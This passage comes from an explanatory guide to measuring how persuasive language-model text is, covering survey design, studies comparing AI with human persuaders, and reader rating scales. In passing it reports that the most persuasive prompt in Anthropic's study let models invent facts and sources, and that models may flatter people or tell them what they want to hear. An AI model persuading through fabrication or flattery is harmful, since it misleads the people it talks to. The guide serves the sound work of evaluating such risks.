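The last row applies to many comparisons between texts, because two competent messages on the same side may differ by only a point. Detecting that difference takes about 9,800 readers for each message, or 3,500 if readers also rate their opinion before reading. An evaluator comparing two models also needs many messages from each, for the reasons given earlier. The correlation between the first and second ratings is an assumption until she has data. She can estimate it by asking a small pilot group the questions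 twice without showing them a message.

### Anthropic's 2024 study

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, used an early version of the before-and-after design. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated it again. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and used one claim from each side of each topic. Five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments for all 56 claims, using four different prompts. Three human participants per claim also wrote arguments. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

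Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class, and the best, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers. The most effective prompt overall allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

In an unusual control condition, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely moved. So people don't change their answers after reading just any argument. But nearly everyone is certain about the freezing point of water, and a half-formed opinion about space ethics could drift much more between two ratings, even with no argument in between. The absolute size of the effects is therefore uncertain. The study's ranking of the models is more reliable, because any drift should have affected every model's score about equally.

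As in the 720-message experiment, the results are more reliable for models than for single texts. Only three people rated each argument, but each model's score is an average over 224 arguments.

### The "Levers" experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who ran the 720-message experiment, later ran a much larger study with a proper control group. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments, conducted between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific. They covered 19 language models and 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part, or 76,977 counting those who took part more than once each time.

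Each participant passed a short writing test, rated three statements about one randomly chosen issue from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. Most then had a conversation with a model meant to persuade them of a set position. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated the statements again, and the researchers estimated the effects with a regression that included the first rating, as in the equation above.

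In the first experiment, a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points compared with the control group, while a static 200-word message from the same model moved them by 6.1. In the third experiment, a message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the model moved them by another 3.6. These results are much more precise than those of Havin and Kleinman, who found no difference between reading and talking. The larger effect of conversation may not come from the back-and-forth itself, because a nine-minute conversation also contains far more argument than a 200-word message. Testing a longer static text would help to separate the effect of the back-and-forth from that of the additional argument.

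The average effect of a conversation ranged from 1.2 points for the smallest model to 11.8 for a later version of GPT-4o. A model trained with ten times as much computation was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points. Detecting an effect that small takes about 19,000 people per group by the formula above, even with a correlation of 0.8, which explains the size of the study.

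### A 2026 experiment with a placebo chat

If the control group does nothing, it misses both the persuasion and the time spent with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) addressed this by having the control group chat about their impressions of autumn. The treatment group had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Both groups answered three questions about the policy immediately before and after the chat.

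The persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.41. On the study's five-point scale this was 0.49 points, or about 12% of the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. For one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, the researchers also sorted the answers into support and everything else, and found that the conversation moved 21% of people to the side it argued for. An evaluator who compares studies has to check whether a percentage point refers to a distance on a scale or to a share of people, because the effect of the same conversation can be reported as "12 points" or "21 points".

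For the eight weeks before this survey, another group had used a chatbot that slipped in arguments against their view whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, and four in ten never encountered the topic. The survey measures a text's effect on people who read it, so it can't show how many people would read it in ordinary life.

### Ceiling effects

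A reader who already rates their support for the tax at 100, the top of the scale, can't go any higher. If a message would raise everyone else's support by 6 points but a fifth of readers start at 100, the measured average increase is 4.8. This limit also shrinks the measured difference between two messages, because readers at or near 100 have little or no room to respond more strongly to the better one.

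The usual way to limit ceiling effects is to choose issues with moderate support, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for the ten issues in the first part of their study. Across their later experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who initially disagreed with the model's position. Some of this gap probably arises because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, though opponents may also have heard fewer of the arguments before.

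Velez and colleagues argued against each participant's own view, which leaves nearly everyone room to move on the scale. This design makes a control group indispensable, because regression to the mean pushes people in the same direction as the argument. Factors other than room on the scale also matter, since the persuasive conversation moved supporters of a basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by only 0.22.

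Both remedies have drawbacks. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions about it, and they expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. Evaluators using either remedy should report what share of the control group answered near the top or bottom of the scale.

### Participants who guess the aim

Someone who reads a one-sided message between two identical sets of questions can easily guess what the study is about. Some people may then report a change of mind just to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. Anthropic noted that participants in its own study may have reported larger shifts to appear persuadable. A control group doesn't remove the problem, since only the message group has an argument to go along with.

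In the best-known test, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) varied how much they told survey participants about the researchers' hypotheses. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), the experiment had more than 12,000 participants, and telling them the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites the same experiment to defend asking people the same question repeatedly.

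*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a different check. In that field experiment, 73% of participants correctly listed effects on political attitudes among the study's likely purposes. The researchers then looked up who had voted in the 2024 US election and found that 28% of participants had falsely claimed to have voted, which suggests a readiness to give answers that look good. If such people had been inflating the results, the effects should have been larger among them, but they were nearly identical to the effects among other participants.

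The two experiments make a large demand effect less likely, but they don't rule it out, because neither involved an AI system arguing with the participant. A demand effect would also make it hard to explain the range of results in the "Levers" study, where all the models argued for a position but their effects ran from about 1 point to 12.

Knowing the study's aim can also make people resist persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed a warning to randomly chosen participants before a conversation with a persuasive model, and according to the title, the warning offered some protection. Participants who work out the purpose on their own may become similarly wary, which would make the measured effect too small. An evaluator can make the purpose less obvious by mixing the tax question with questions on other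 topics in the first round. She can also ask participants what they thought the study was about, but only after they have given their second rating.

### Anchoring on the first answer

People may also stick to their first answer because they remember it and want to seem consistent. Anthropic suspected this because most of its participants changed their answers by one point or not at all. This anchoring would make a text look less persuasive than it is.

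Clifford, Sheagley and Piston ran six studies to test whether asking participants for a first rating biases the results, and concluded in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020) that it does not. Many researchers adopted the design as a result. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, then repeated six classic political science experiments with and without a first rating, in three samples totalling 13,163 US adults. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, reports that asking the question more than once consistently shrank the effects, but only slightly on average.

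The larger study is the better guide, so an evaluator should expect anchoring to shrink the measured effect somewhat. The first rating is still usually worth having. If anchoring reduces a six-point effect to 5.5 points, detecting the smaller effect with a first rating takes 117 people per group, while detecting the full six points without one takes 272. At a correlation of 0.8, anchoring would have to remove 40% of the effect before the first rating stopped helping. If the exact size of the effect matters, the evaluator can ask the first question a few days before the main survey, so that people are less likely to remember their answer. She can also omit it for a random subset of participants and check whether their results differ.

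It is riskier to have each person read both texts. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, analyse designs in which half the participants see condition A and then B, the other half see B and then A, and everyone gives a rating after each. The danger is carryover, when the first text still affects the second rating. If τ is the true effect and δ now stands for the average carryover from reading the control text first minus the average carryover from reading the message first, then combining both rounds gives

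τ + δ/2

Suppose the drinks-tax message raises support by 6 points and the full effect remains a few minutes later, when the person reads the unrelated text. The unrelated text has no carryover, so δ is 0 − 6 = −6, and the combined estimate is 6 − 3 = 3 points, half the true effect. A persuasive text is likely to cause this problem, because a lasting change of opinion is a form of carryover.

Researchers often test for carryover and combine the rounds if they detect none. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, this test has less power than a test of the treatment effect using the first round alone. A study may therefore miss carryover large enough to ruin its estimate. They still endorse the design when researchers have independent reasons to expect equal carryover, and they recommend reporting how much carryover it would take to overturn the conclusion.

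### Dropout

A first rating makes the survey longer, which may cause some people to drop out. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes the sample stays the same size. That assumption is fairly safe here, because with a correlation of 0.8, the evaluator would have to lose 64% of her sample to cancel the gain.

Losing participants after assignment is more dangerous. Suppose 3% of the message group leave because the message annoys them, and the rest average 56 against 50 in the control group. In the worst case, everyone who left would have answered 0. The true average would then be 54.3 and the effect 4.3 points instead of 6. If 20% left, the same assumption would give a negative effect. For an effect of this size, losing a few percent of the group is therefore tolerable, but losing 20% leaves the result open to serious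 doubt.

In the "Levers" experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated every analysis, replacing each missing second rating with the same person's first rating, which assumes that the people who left had not changed their minds. The effect of GPT-4o in the first experiment fell from 8.4 to 8.2 points, and the main conclusions did not change. This check requires a first rating, without which the evaluator knows little about the opinions of the people who left.

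### Fading effects

Most surveys ask for the second rating immediately after the text, when its effect is probably near its peak. In the first "Levers" experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month. Both rows of figures below include only the people who answered both times.

| Effect compared with the control group | Straight after | One month later | Share remaining |
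|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 pp | 3.2 pp | 36% |
| Static message | 6.1 pp | 3.0 pp | 50% |

Participants had a second conversation with GPT-4o, on a wider range of issues, and 42% of its effect remained after a month. These results count against the idea that people had only been going along with the researchers, since they had less reason to do so a month later. The conversation was clearly more persuasive than the other format at first, but a month later its advantage was only 0.2 points. The standard errors were 0.5 and 0.8 points, so there could still be a real difference of about a point. A company choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet might reach different conclusions from the immediate results and the one-month results.

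Velez and colleagues found a somewhat slower decline on another subject. People who had discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable towards it than people whose chatbot gave a balanced view. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. In both studies the effect shrank considerably but did not vanish. Two measurements can't show whether the decline was steady or happened mostly on the first day. In the "Levers" study, everyone had also read a debriefing before the second measurement, which could have weakened the effect.

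A follow-up needs a much larger sample than the main survey because it has to detect a smaller effect. Detecting 3.2 points instead of 8.8 takes about 7.7 times as many people, all of whom must complete the follow-up. Velez and colleagues paid participants for using the chatbot weekly, but 19% still did not complete the final survey after eight weeks. The evaluator should therefore calculate the sample size from the effect she expects to remain, add enough people to make up for dropouts, and survey the control group again on the same day as the message group.

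## Choosing what to compare generated text with

The drinks-tax experiment compares a model's message with a text about an unrelated subject. That comparison shows whether the message persuades readers, but a campaign manager would also want to know whether it persuades them better than the leaflet her staff would have written. Developers and regulators often ask whether language models are more persuasive than people. The answer depends on who those people are, how they prepared, and whether they wrote a single message or held a conversation.

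Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes between the typical person, the typical professional doing her usual job, and the most persuasive people alive, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person. A model could easily be more persuasive than the typical person but less persuasive than the best, so the claim that a model is "more persuasive than humans" means little unless it specifies which humans.

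### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. It consisted of four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments measured opinions of UK policies before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. A computer chose whether the partner was a person or a language model, and nobody told the participant which. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political subject.

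| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no preparation | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation, 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
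| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation, eight paid hours of research, five practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The AI average is about 12.9 points in every row, so AI's lead varies only because the human results differ. Someone who saw only the top row could report that AI is nearly three times as persuasive as humans, while someone who saw only the bottom row could report that it is about one and a half times as persuasive.

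The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 survey workers who had competed over four rounds. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policies everyone would argue for, which should have favoured them. Because they differed from random laypeople in skill, pay, preparation and choice of issues, the experiment can't show which of these made them more persuasive. The leads have margins of error of about 1.5 points either way, so the order of the three stronger groups is uncertain.

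A few people could be as persuasive as the AI even if the average person is not. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments separately. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates are rough because most persuaders held fewer than 30 conversations, and the method pulls each estimate towards the average for that persuader's group. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have been significantly above it by chance.

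The contest still leaves out many skilled persuaders, including experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, as well as friends or doctors whom the reader already trusts. Linch counts relationship-building and mass persuasion as part of the skill, and gives more weight to AI's apparent influence in the world than to these experiments. On that basis, Linch places current systems between the typical person and the typical professional. This ranking is compatible with AI beating a world champion debater in a 14-minute text conversation.

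### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The researchers also added a version of the AI limited to the debaters' length and speed.

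A timer can slow a model down, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. Let *E* be the debaters' average message length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of planned conversations already finished. The next day's target was

(*E* − *pM*)/(1 − *p*)

If the goal is an average of 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. This method matches average length over the whole experiment, though individual messages vary.

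Coaching raised the debaters' effect by 1.0 point to 9.7 points, the best human result, but the gain could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). The unrestricted AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger. The difference between the coached debaters and the restricted AI was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver in the time available. The evidence is consistent with this, but the experiment changed length, speed and the number of claims together. A slower conversation also gives people more time to think of objections.

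The comparison was also slightly unequal. Conversations with the restricted AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with coached debaters 4.7, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. The chat software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a professional could do elsewhere.

Whether the restricted or the unrestricted AI makes the fairer comparison depends on what the comparison is for. The unrestricted AI is the better choice for a campaign deciding between staff and software, because the campaign would have no reason to slow its software down. The restricted AI is better for finding out whether AI makes better use of the same number of words than people do. The best-prepared humans matched the AI in that comparison.

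### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1).

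The paper describes this as more than three times as effective. The ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary giving. AppcoUK's record supports this, since it had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Canvassers also usually speak to donors, but in this study they had to type.

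In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

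### Why a 2025 meta-analysis found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) averaged the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The average advantage for AI was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as in the drinks-tax example, the average advantage is half a point and the top of the interval is 2.3 points. Huang and Wang's older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, also found AI and people about equally persuasive. The AI agents it covered included virtual assistants and robot journalists.

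Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and five of their 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the 12 tested single messages, which gave the AI no chance to answer objections or add information. The human persuasion they compared AI with varied even more, and included crowd workers' messages, campaign advertisements and paid persuaders in a quiz who sometimes had to argue for wrong answers. Nearly half the participants came from one paper that compared a chatbot with advertisements. Two results were readers' ratings of the messages and didn't measure whether opinions changed.

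About 76% of the variation between the results was beyond what chance would explain, so the average of 0.02 does not describe a typical comparison. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model type, format and subject together, these seemed to explain most of the variation, and conversations favoured AI more than single messages did. But the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and it also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors were equal. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

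Older models and single messages could plausibly explain the low average, but a study that uses both can still find a difference between the model and people. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested single messages by GPT-4 against messages by professional political consultants, with 4,955 participants. GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. The advantage was significant only for positions associated with the American right, such as opposing vaccine mandates. On the opposite positions, the two were about equal. Testing only one side of each issue would therefore have given a misleading comparison with experts.

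The choice of studies can also change the conclusion. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gave nearly the same question to an automated system, which found eight usable studies, five of them also in the 2025 analysis. The system's average was 0.14 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. It included a newer study and, by mistake, one that measured which messages people preferred, not how persuasive they were. The paper treats the two averages as broadly in agreement because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too loose for this question because it would cover the gap between no advantage and a five-point one.

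### AI against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with a video advertisement, a comparison that matters to campaigns. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In August 2025, some participants watched a 30–60 second advertisement in which an advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition rates. Others discussed the policy with one of four chatbots, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. The advertisement raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3.

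This is good evidence that a chatbot conversation persuaded more people than a short video. It doesn't show that AI argues better than the people who wrote the video, because the chatbots typically produced 614 words over seven turns and could respond to each person. To separate the effect of the writer from that of the format, the researchers could have added a video scripted by the AI or a chat with a human.

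The same experiment was meant to include an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but because of a technical fault, viewers saw a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used a result from an earlier study, in which such an advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. When they reweighted that study's participants to resemble their own, the effect fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is 3.9 more than the original figure and 7.7 more than the reweighted one. The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models and had no human comparison. Only four of the seven models were therefore compared with an advertisement in the same experiment, and only on immigration.

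A study needs to describe the AI side of the comparison, including the prompt, as fully as the human side. In the second experiment, GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people with a plain instruction to persuade but only 11.0% when told to rely on information. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17.4% and 20.3%. The choice of prompt could decide which model comes first, although the gap under the plain prompt is within the margin of error. In the opinion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told all their models to rely on information, which may have made some of them less persuasive.

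### Informed deliberation as a standard

Comparing generated text with an advertisement can show how persuasive the text is, but not whether its influence is good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing AI's influence with the effect of a deliberative poll. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in the average answer estimates how opinion moves when people have time and information.

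Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss a set of these proposals with one of six models or, in the control condition, to chat about travel. They did not instruct the models to persuade. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in opinion after the AI conversations with the change in the original poll.

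The two sets of changes were positively correlated for proposals on both US politics (p = 0.02) and AI chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none. The control group showed no significant association, but it was only a third as large as the discussion group, which made its averages noisier and any association harder to detect.

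The standard resembles Tarsney's test of deception, under which a text is deceptive if it moves a reader away from the view they would hold after full reflection. A deliberative poll estimates that view for a whole population, which takes far fewer resources than estimating it for each reader. The poll also lets people who disagree about a policy agree on a fair way to discuss it. Accepting the standard, though, requires assuming that the organisers chose balanced materials and experts, that participants changed their minds for reasons they endorsed, and that the result still holds years later for a different group.

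Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing materials and that the ideal behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. Poll results also go out of date. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, they favoured recent polls on subjects that had changed little, even if that meant leaving out more pressing ones such as immigration. Half of the 12 topics are about chatbots themselves. A model could also depart from a poll because it gives people better information than the organisers did, and the benchmark would count this against it.

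More basically, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes. If deliberation moves three proposals by 2, 4 and 6 points and a chatbot moves them by 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is perfect even though the chatbot has moved people three times as far. Averages also don't show what happens to individuals. Suppose two people start at 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale. Deliberation might bring both to 6, while a chatbot leaves one at 4 and moves the other to 8. The average rises by one point in both cases, but only deliberation brings the two people's ratings closer together.

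In the original polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after the AI conversations it barely changed. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, but their data can't confirm this.

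The benchmark is therefore more useful for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. If a model moves people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, someone should read the conversations to find out why. Agreement with the poll doesn't show that the model was honest, since a false claim can move people in the same direction as a true one. The benchmark also did little to separate the six models, whose effects on opinion did not differ significantly.

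### Choosing and reporting a baseline

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, says that people judging chatbots should always ask, "Compared to what?" For the drinks-tax message, the evaluator could follow these rules:

1. Compare the message with what readers would otherwise see. If the campaign would have sent a leaflet by its own staff, that leaflet is the baseline. If it would have sent nothing, the control condition is enough.
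2. Test both in the same experiment, with random assignment. A result borrowed from another study brings different participants and a different date with it.
3. Use several human texts, for the same reason as several AI texts.
4. Report how the human writers were chosen, what they earned, how long they prepared and whether they received feedback. Give the model's exact version and prompt, and say who picked the drafts.
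5. Keep the position, format and length the same if the question is who argues better. If the question is which product works better, let each side use its normal format and describe the result as a comparison of products.
6. Tell both groups the same thing about the author. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.
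7. Report each side's effect against the control condition, then the difference between them with its interval. A ratio can look impressive merely because the human effect was close to zero.
8. Name the baseline in the headline result. "4.6 points more persuasive than elite debaters in a text chat" is a finding that another researcher can check, and "superhuman persuasion" is not.

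## Asking readers how convincing a text is

The experiments with debaters and canvassers needed thousands of participants. Asking people how convincing they find a text is much easier, because a few dozen readers can rate several drafts in ten minutes, without a control group. Health campaigns have long used such ratings to choose between advertisements. According to *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), much of the research on persuasive language models also concerns how people perceive the texts. An evaluator who relies on ratings assumes that the text readers find most convincing is also the one that changes their opinions most.

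### Rating questions and scales

The simplest method is to ask a single question, such as "How convincing is this message?", with answers from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). Some readers will take "convincing" to mean well written, and others true or likely to persuade other people. So researchers usually ask several questions, called items, and average the answers into a scale.

Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, built a scale for rating how persuasive a message is. They collected 60 items from 15 earlier papers, then removed duplicates and reworded others, leaving 30. They added four items to catch careless answers, including the word "ineffective", which nobody should endorse along with "effective". Then 92 people gave 249 sets of ratings to messages about healthy eating. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, helped them cut the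 list to nine items in three groups. They tested the scale again on 573 sets of ratings of messages about email security.

| Group | Example of an item | What the reader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "This message is accurate" | The message |
| Effectiveness | "This message will cause changes in my behavior" | Its effect on herself |
| Capability | "This message has the potential to inspire users" | Its effect on other people |

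These groups can give different results for the same text. A reader might call the drinks-tax message accurate, feel sure that it had no effect on her and still expect it to sway her neighbours. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) mention a related pattern in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In this pattern, the third-person effect, people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. An evaluator should therefore report the groups separately and never compare one text's score for quality with another's for effectiveness.

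Several items give a steadier score than one because the quirks of each question partly cancel out. If *k* is the number of items and *r* the average correlation between them, a common measure of a scale's reliability is

α = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If items have an average correlation of 0.6, a three-item scale has a reliability of 0.82 and a nine-item scale has 0.93. High reliability shows that the items consistently measure the same thing, but that thing could be how well the text is written or how much readers agree with it. Thomas and colleagues recommend ratings partly because measuring actual persuasion takes more effort, outside events can interfere with it, and withholding a helpful message from a control group may be unethical. These are good reasons to want a substitute, but they don't show that ratings are an adequate one.

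### Scales for stories

A story may contain no argument to rate, so researchers often ask how absorbed its readers were. The best-known measure is the transportation scale, which Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published in 2000. Readers say how far they agree with statements about picturing the events, feeling moved and wanting to know the ending. Researchers reverse the scores for statements that indicate low absorption, such as one about the reader's mind wandering.

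Green and Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to those it implied. But this pattern could have appeared even if the story had changed nobody's beliefs. People who already think drinks taxes close shops, for example, may become more absorbed in the story of the shopkeeper ruined by the tax because it fits their view. The evaluator still needs a control group that reads a different story.

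To find out whether absorption in a story affects readers' beliefs, a researcher could randomly assign readers to a vivid version or a flat one containing the same events. If the vivid version is more absorbing and also changes beliefs more, absorption is a plausible explanation, but the vivid details may also have changed beliefs because they were easier to remember.

### Comparing texts in pairs

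Some readers rarely give a text a score above 5, while others give almost everything a 7. An evaluator can avoid this problem by showing each reader two texts and asking which is more convincing. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) uses this method because earlier work found it more reliable than separate ratings, especially for subjective judgements. The study varied how emotional one argument was and checked whether its ranking against the same second argument changed.

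The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If texts A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a reader chooses A is

P(A beats B) = e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*)

Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the scores:

*a* − *b* = ln(P(A beats B)/P(B beats A))

If A wins 60 comparisons out of 100, the gap is ln(60/40) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If each comparison comes from a different reader, the standard error is √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81 and barely rules out a tie, which would be a gap of 0.

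The model can rank many texts even if readers haven't compared every pair. If A leads B by 0.41 and B leads C by 0.41, A should lead C by 0.81 (the 0.41s are rounded up) and win about 69% of their comparisons. If A and C tie when readers compare them directly, a single score per text doesn't describe the readers' preferences well. Perhaps they prefer A's evidence to B's but judge A and C on length.

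Bradley–Terry scores are only relative. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the top-scoring text may still convince nobody. The gap between two scores also measures how consistently readers prefer one text, rather than how much better it is. If every reader finds A slightly clearer than B, A wins all 100 comparisons and the estimated gap is infinite, even if both texts move opinions by 6 points.

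Dönmez and Falenska used paired comparison on posts from r/ChangeMyView written before 2016. They had three language models answer the posts, then asked crowdworkers to compare these answers with human comments that had earned a delta, which the forum's users award when a comment changes their view. In 83% of comparisons, the workers thought the model's answer was more likely to change the poster's view, a gap of about 1.6 in log-odds.

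The human comments had changed the posters' views, but the posters never saw the models' answers. Those answers might have worked even better, but the 83% is only a prediction by people other than the posters. The workers may also have favored the models' answers for being courteous. Nearly all of these answers expressed trust in the poster, often with phrases such as "I understand your perspective", while the successful human comments did so fairly rarely. Dönmez and Falenska suggest that this style could make people easier to influence. To test that, researchers would have to measure people's opinions before and after they read courteous and blunt versions of the same argument.

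### Whether higher-rated texts persuade more

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, tested the assumption behind these ratings in a 2018 review. He gathered studies that measured both how persuasive people thought two messages were and how persuasive the messages actually were. Across 151 pairs, the higher-rated message was more persuasive 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Ratings may therefore be slightly informative, but an evaluator who relied on them would still pick the less persuasive message about four times in ten.

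An earlier review seems to contradict this. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. They concluded that ratings are valuable for planning campaigns. They corrected this figure for imprecise measurement, so the raw correlation was lower. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, for example, it would be about 0.33.

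Both findings can be true because the 0.41 comes from comparing readers, while the 58% comes from comparing messages. A reader-level correlation shows whether people who rate a message highly also hold more favourable attitudes. To choose between messages, an evaluator needs the message-level correlation, which is calculated from each message's average rating and average outcome.

O'Keefe made up a small dataset to show how far ratings of persuasiveness can differ from outcomes. Each of three messages has four readers, who rate how persuasive it is. Each reader also has an outcome score, such as their support for a policy after reading.

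| Message | Readers' ratings | The same readers' outcomes | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 67 | 63 |
| B | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 48, 58, 68, 78 | 52, 62, 72, 82 | 63 | 67 |

The messages rank A, B, C by rating but C, B, A by outcome, so the rank correlation between ratings and outcomes is −1.

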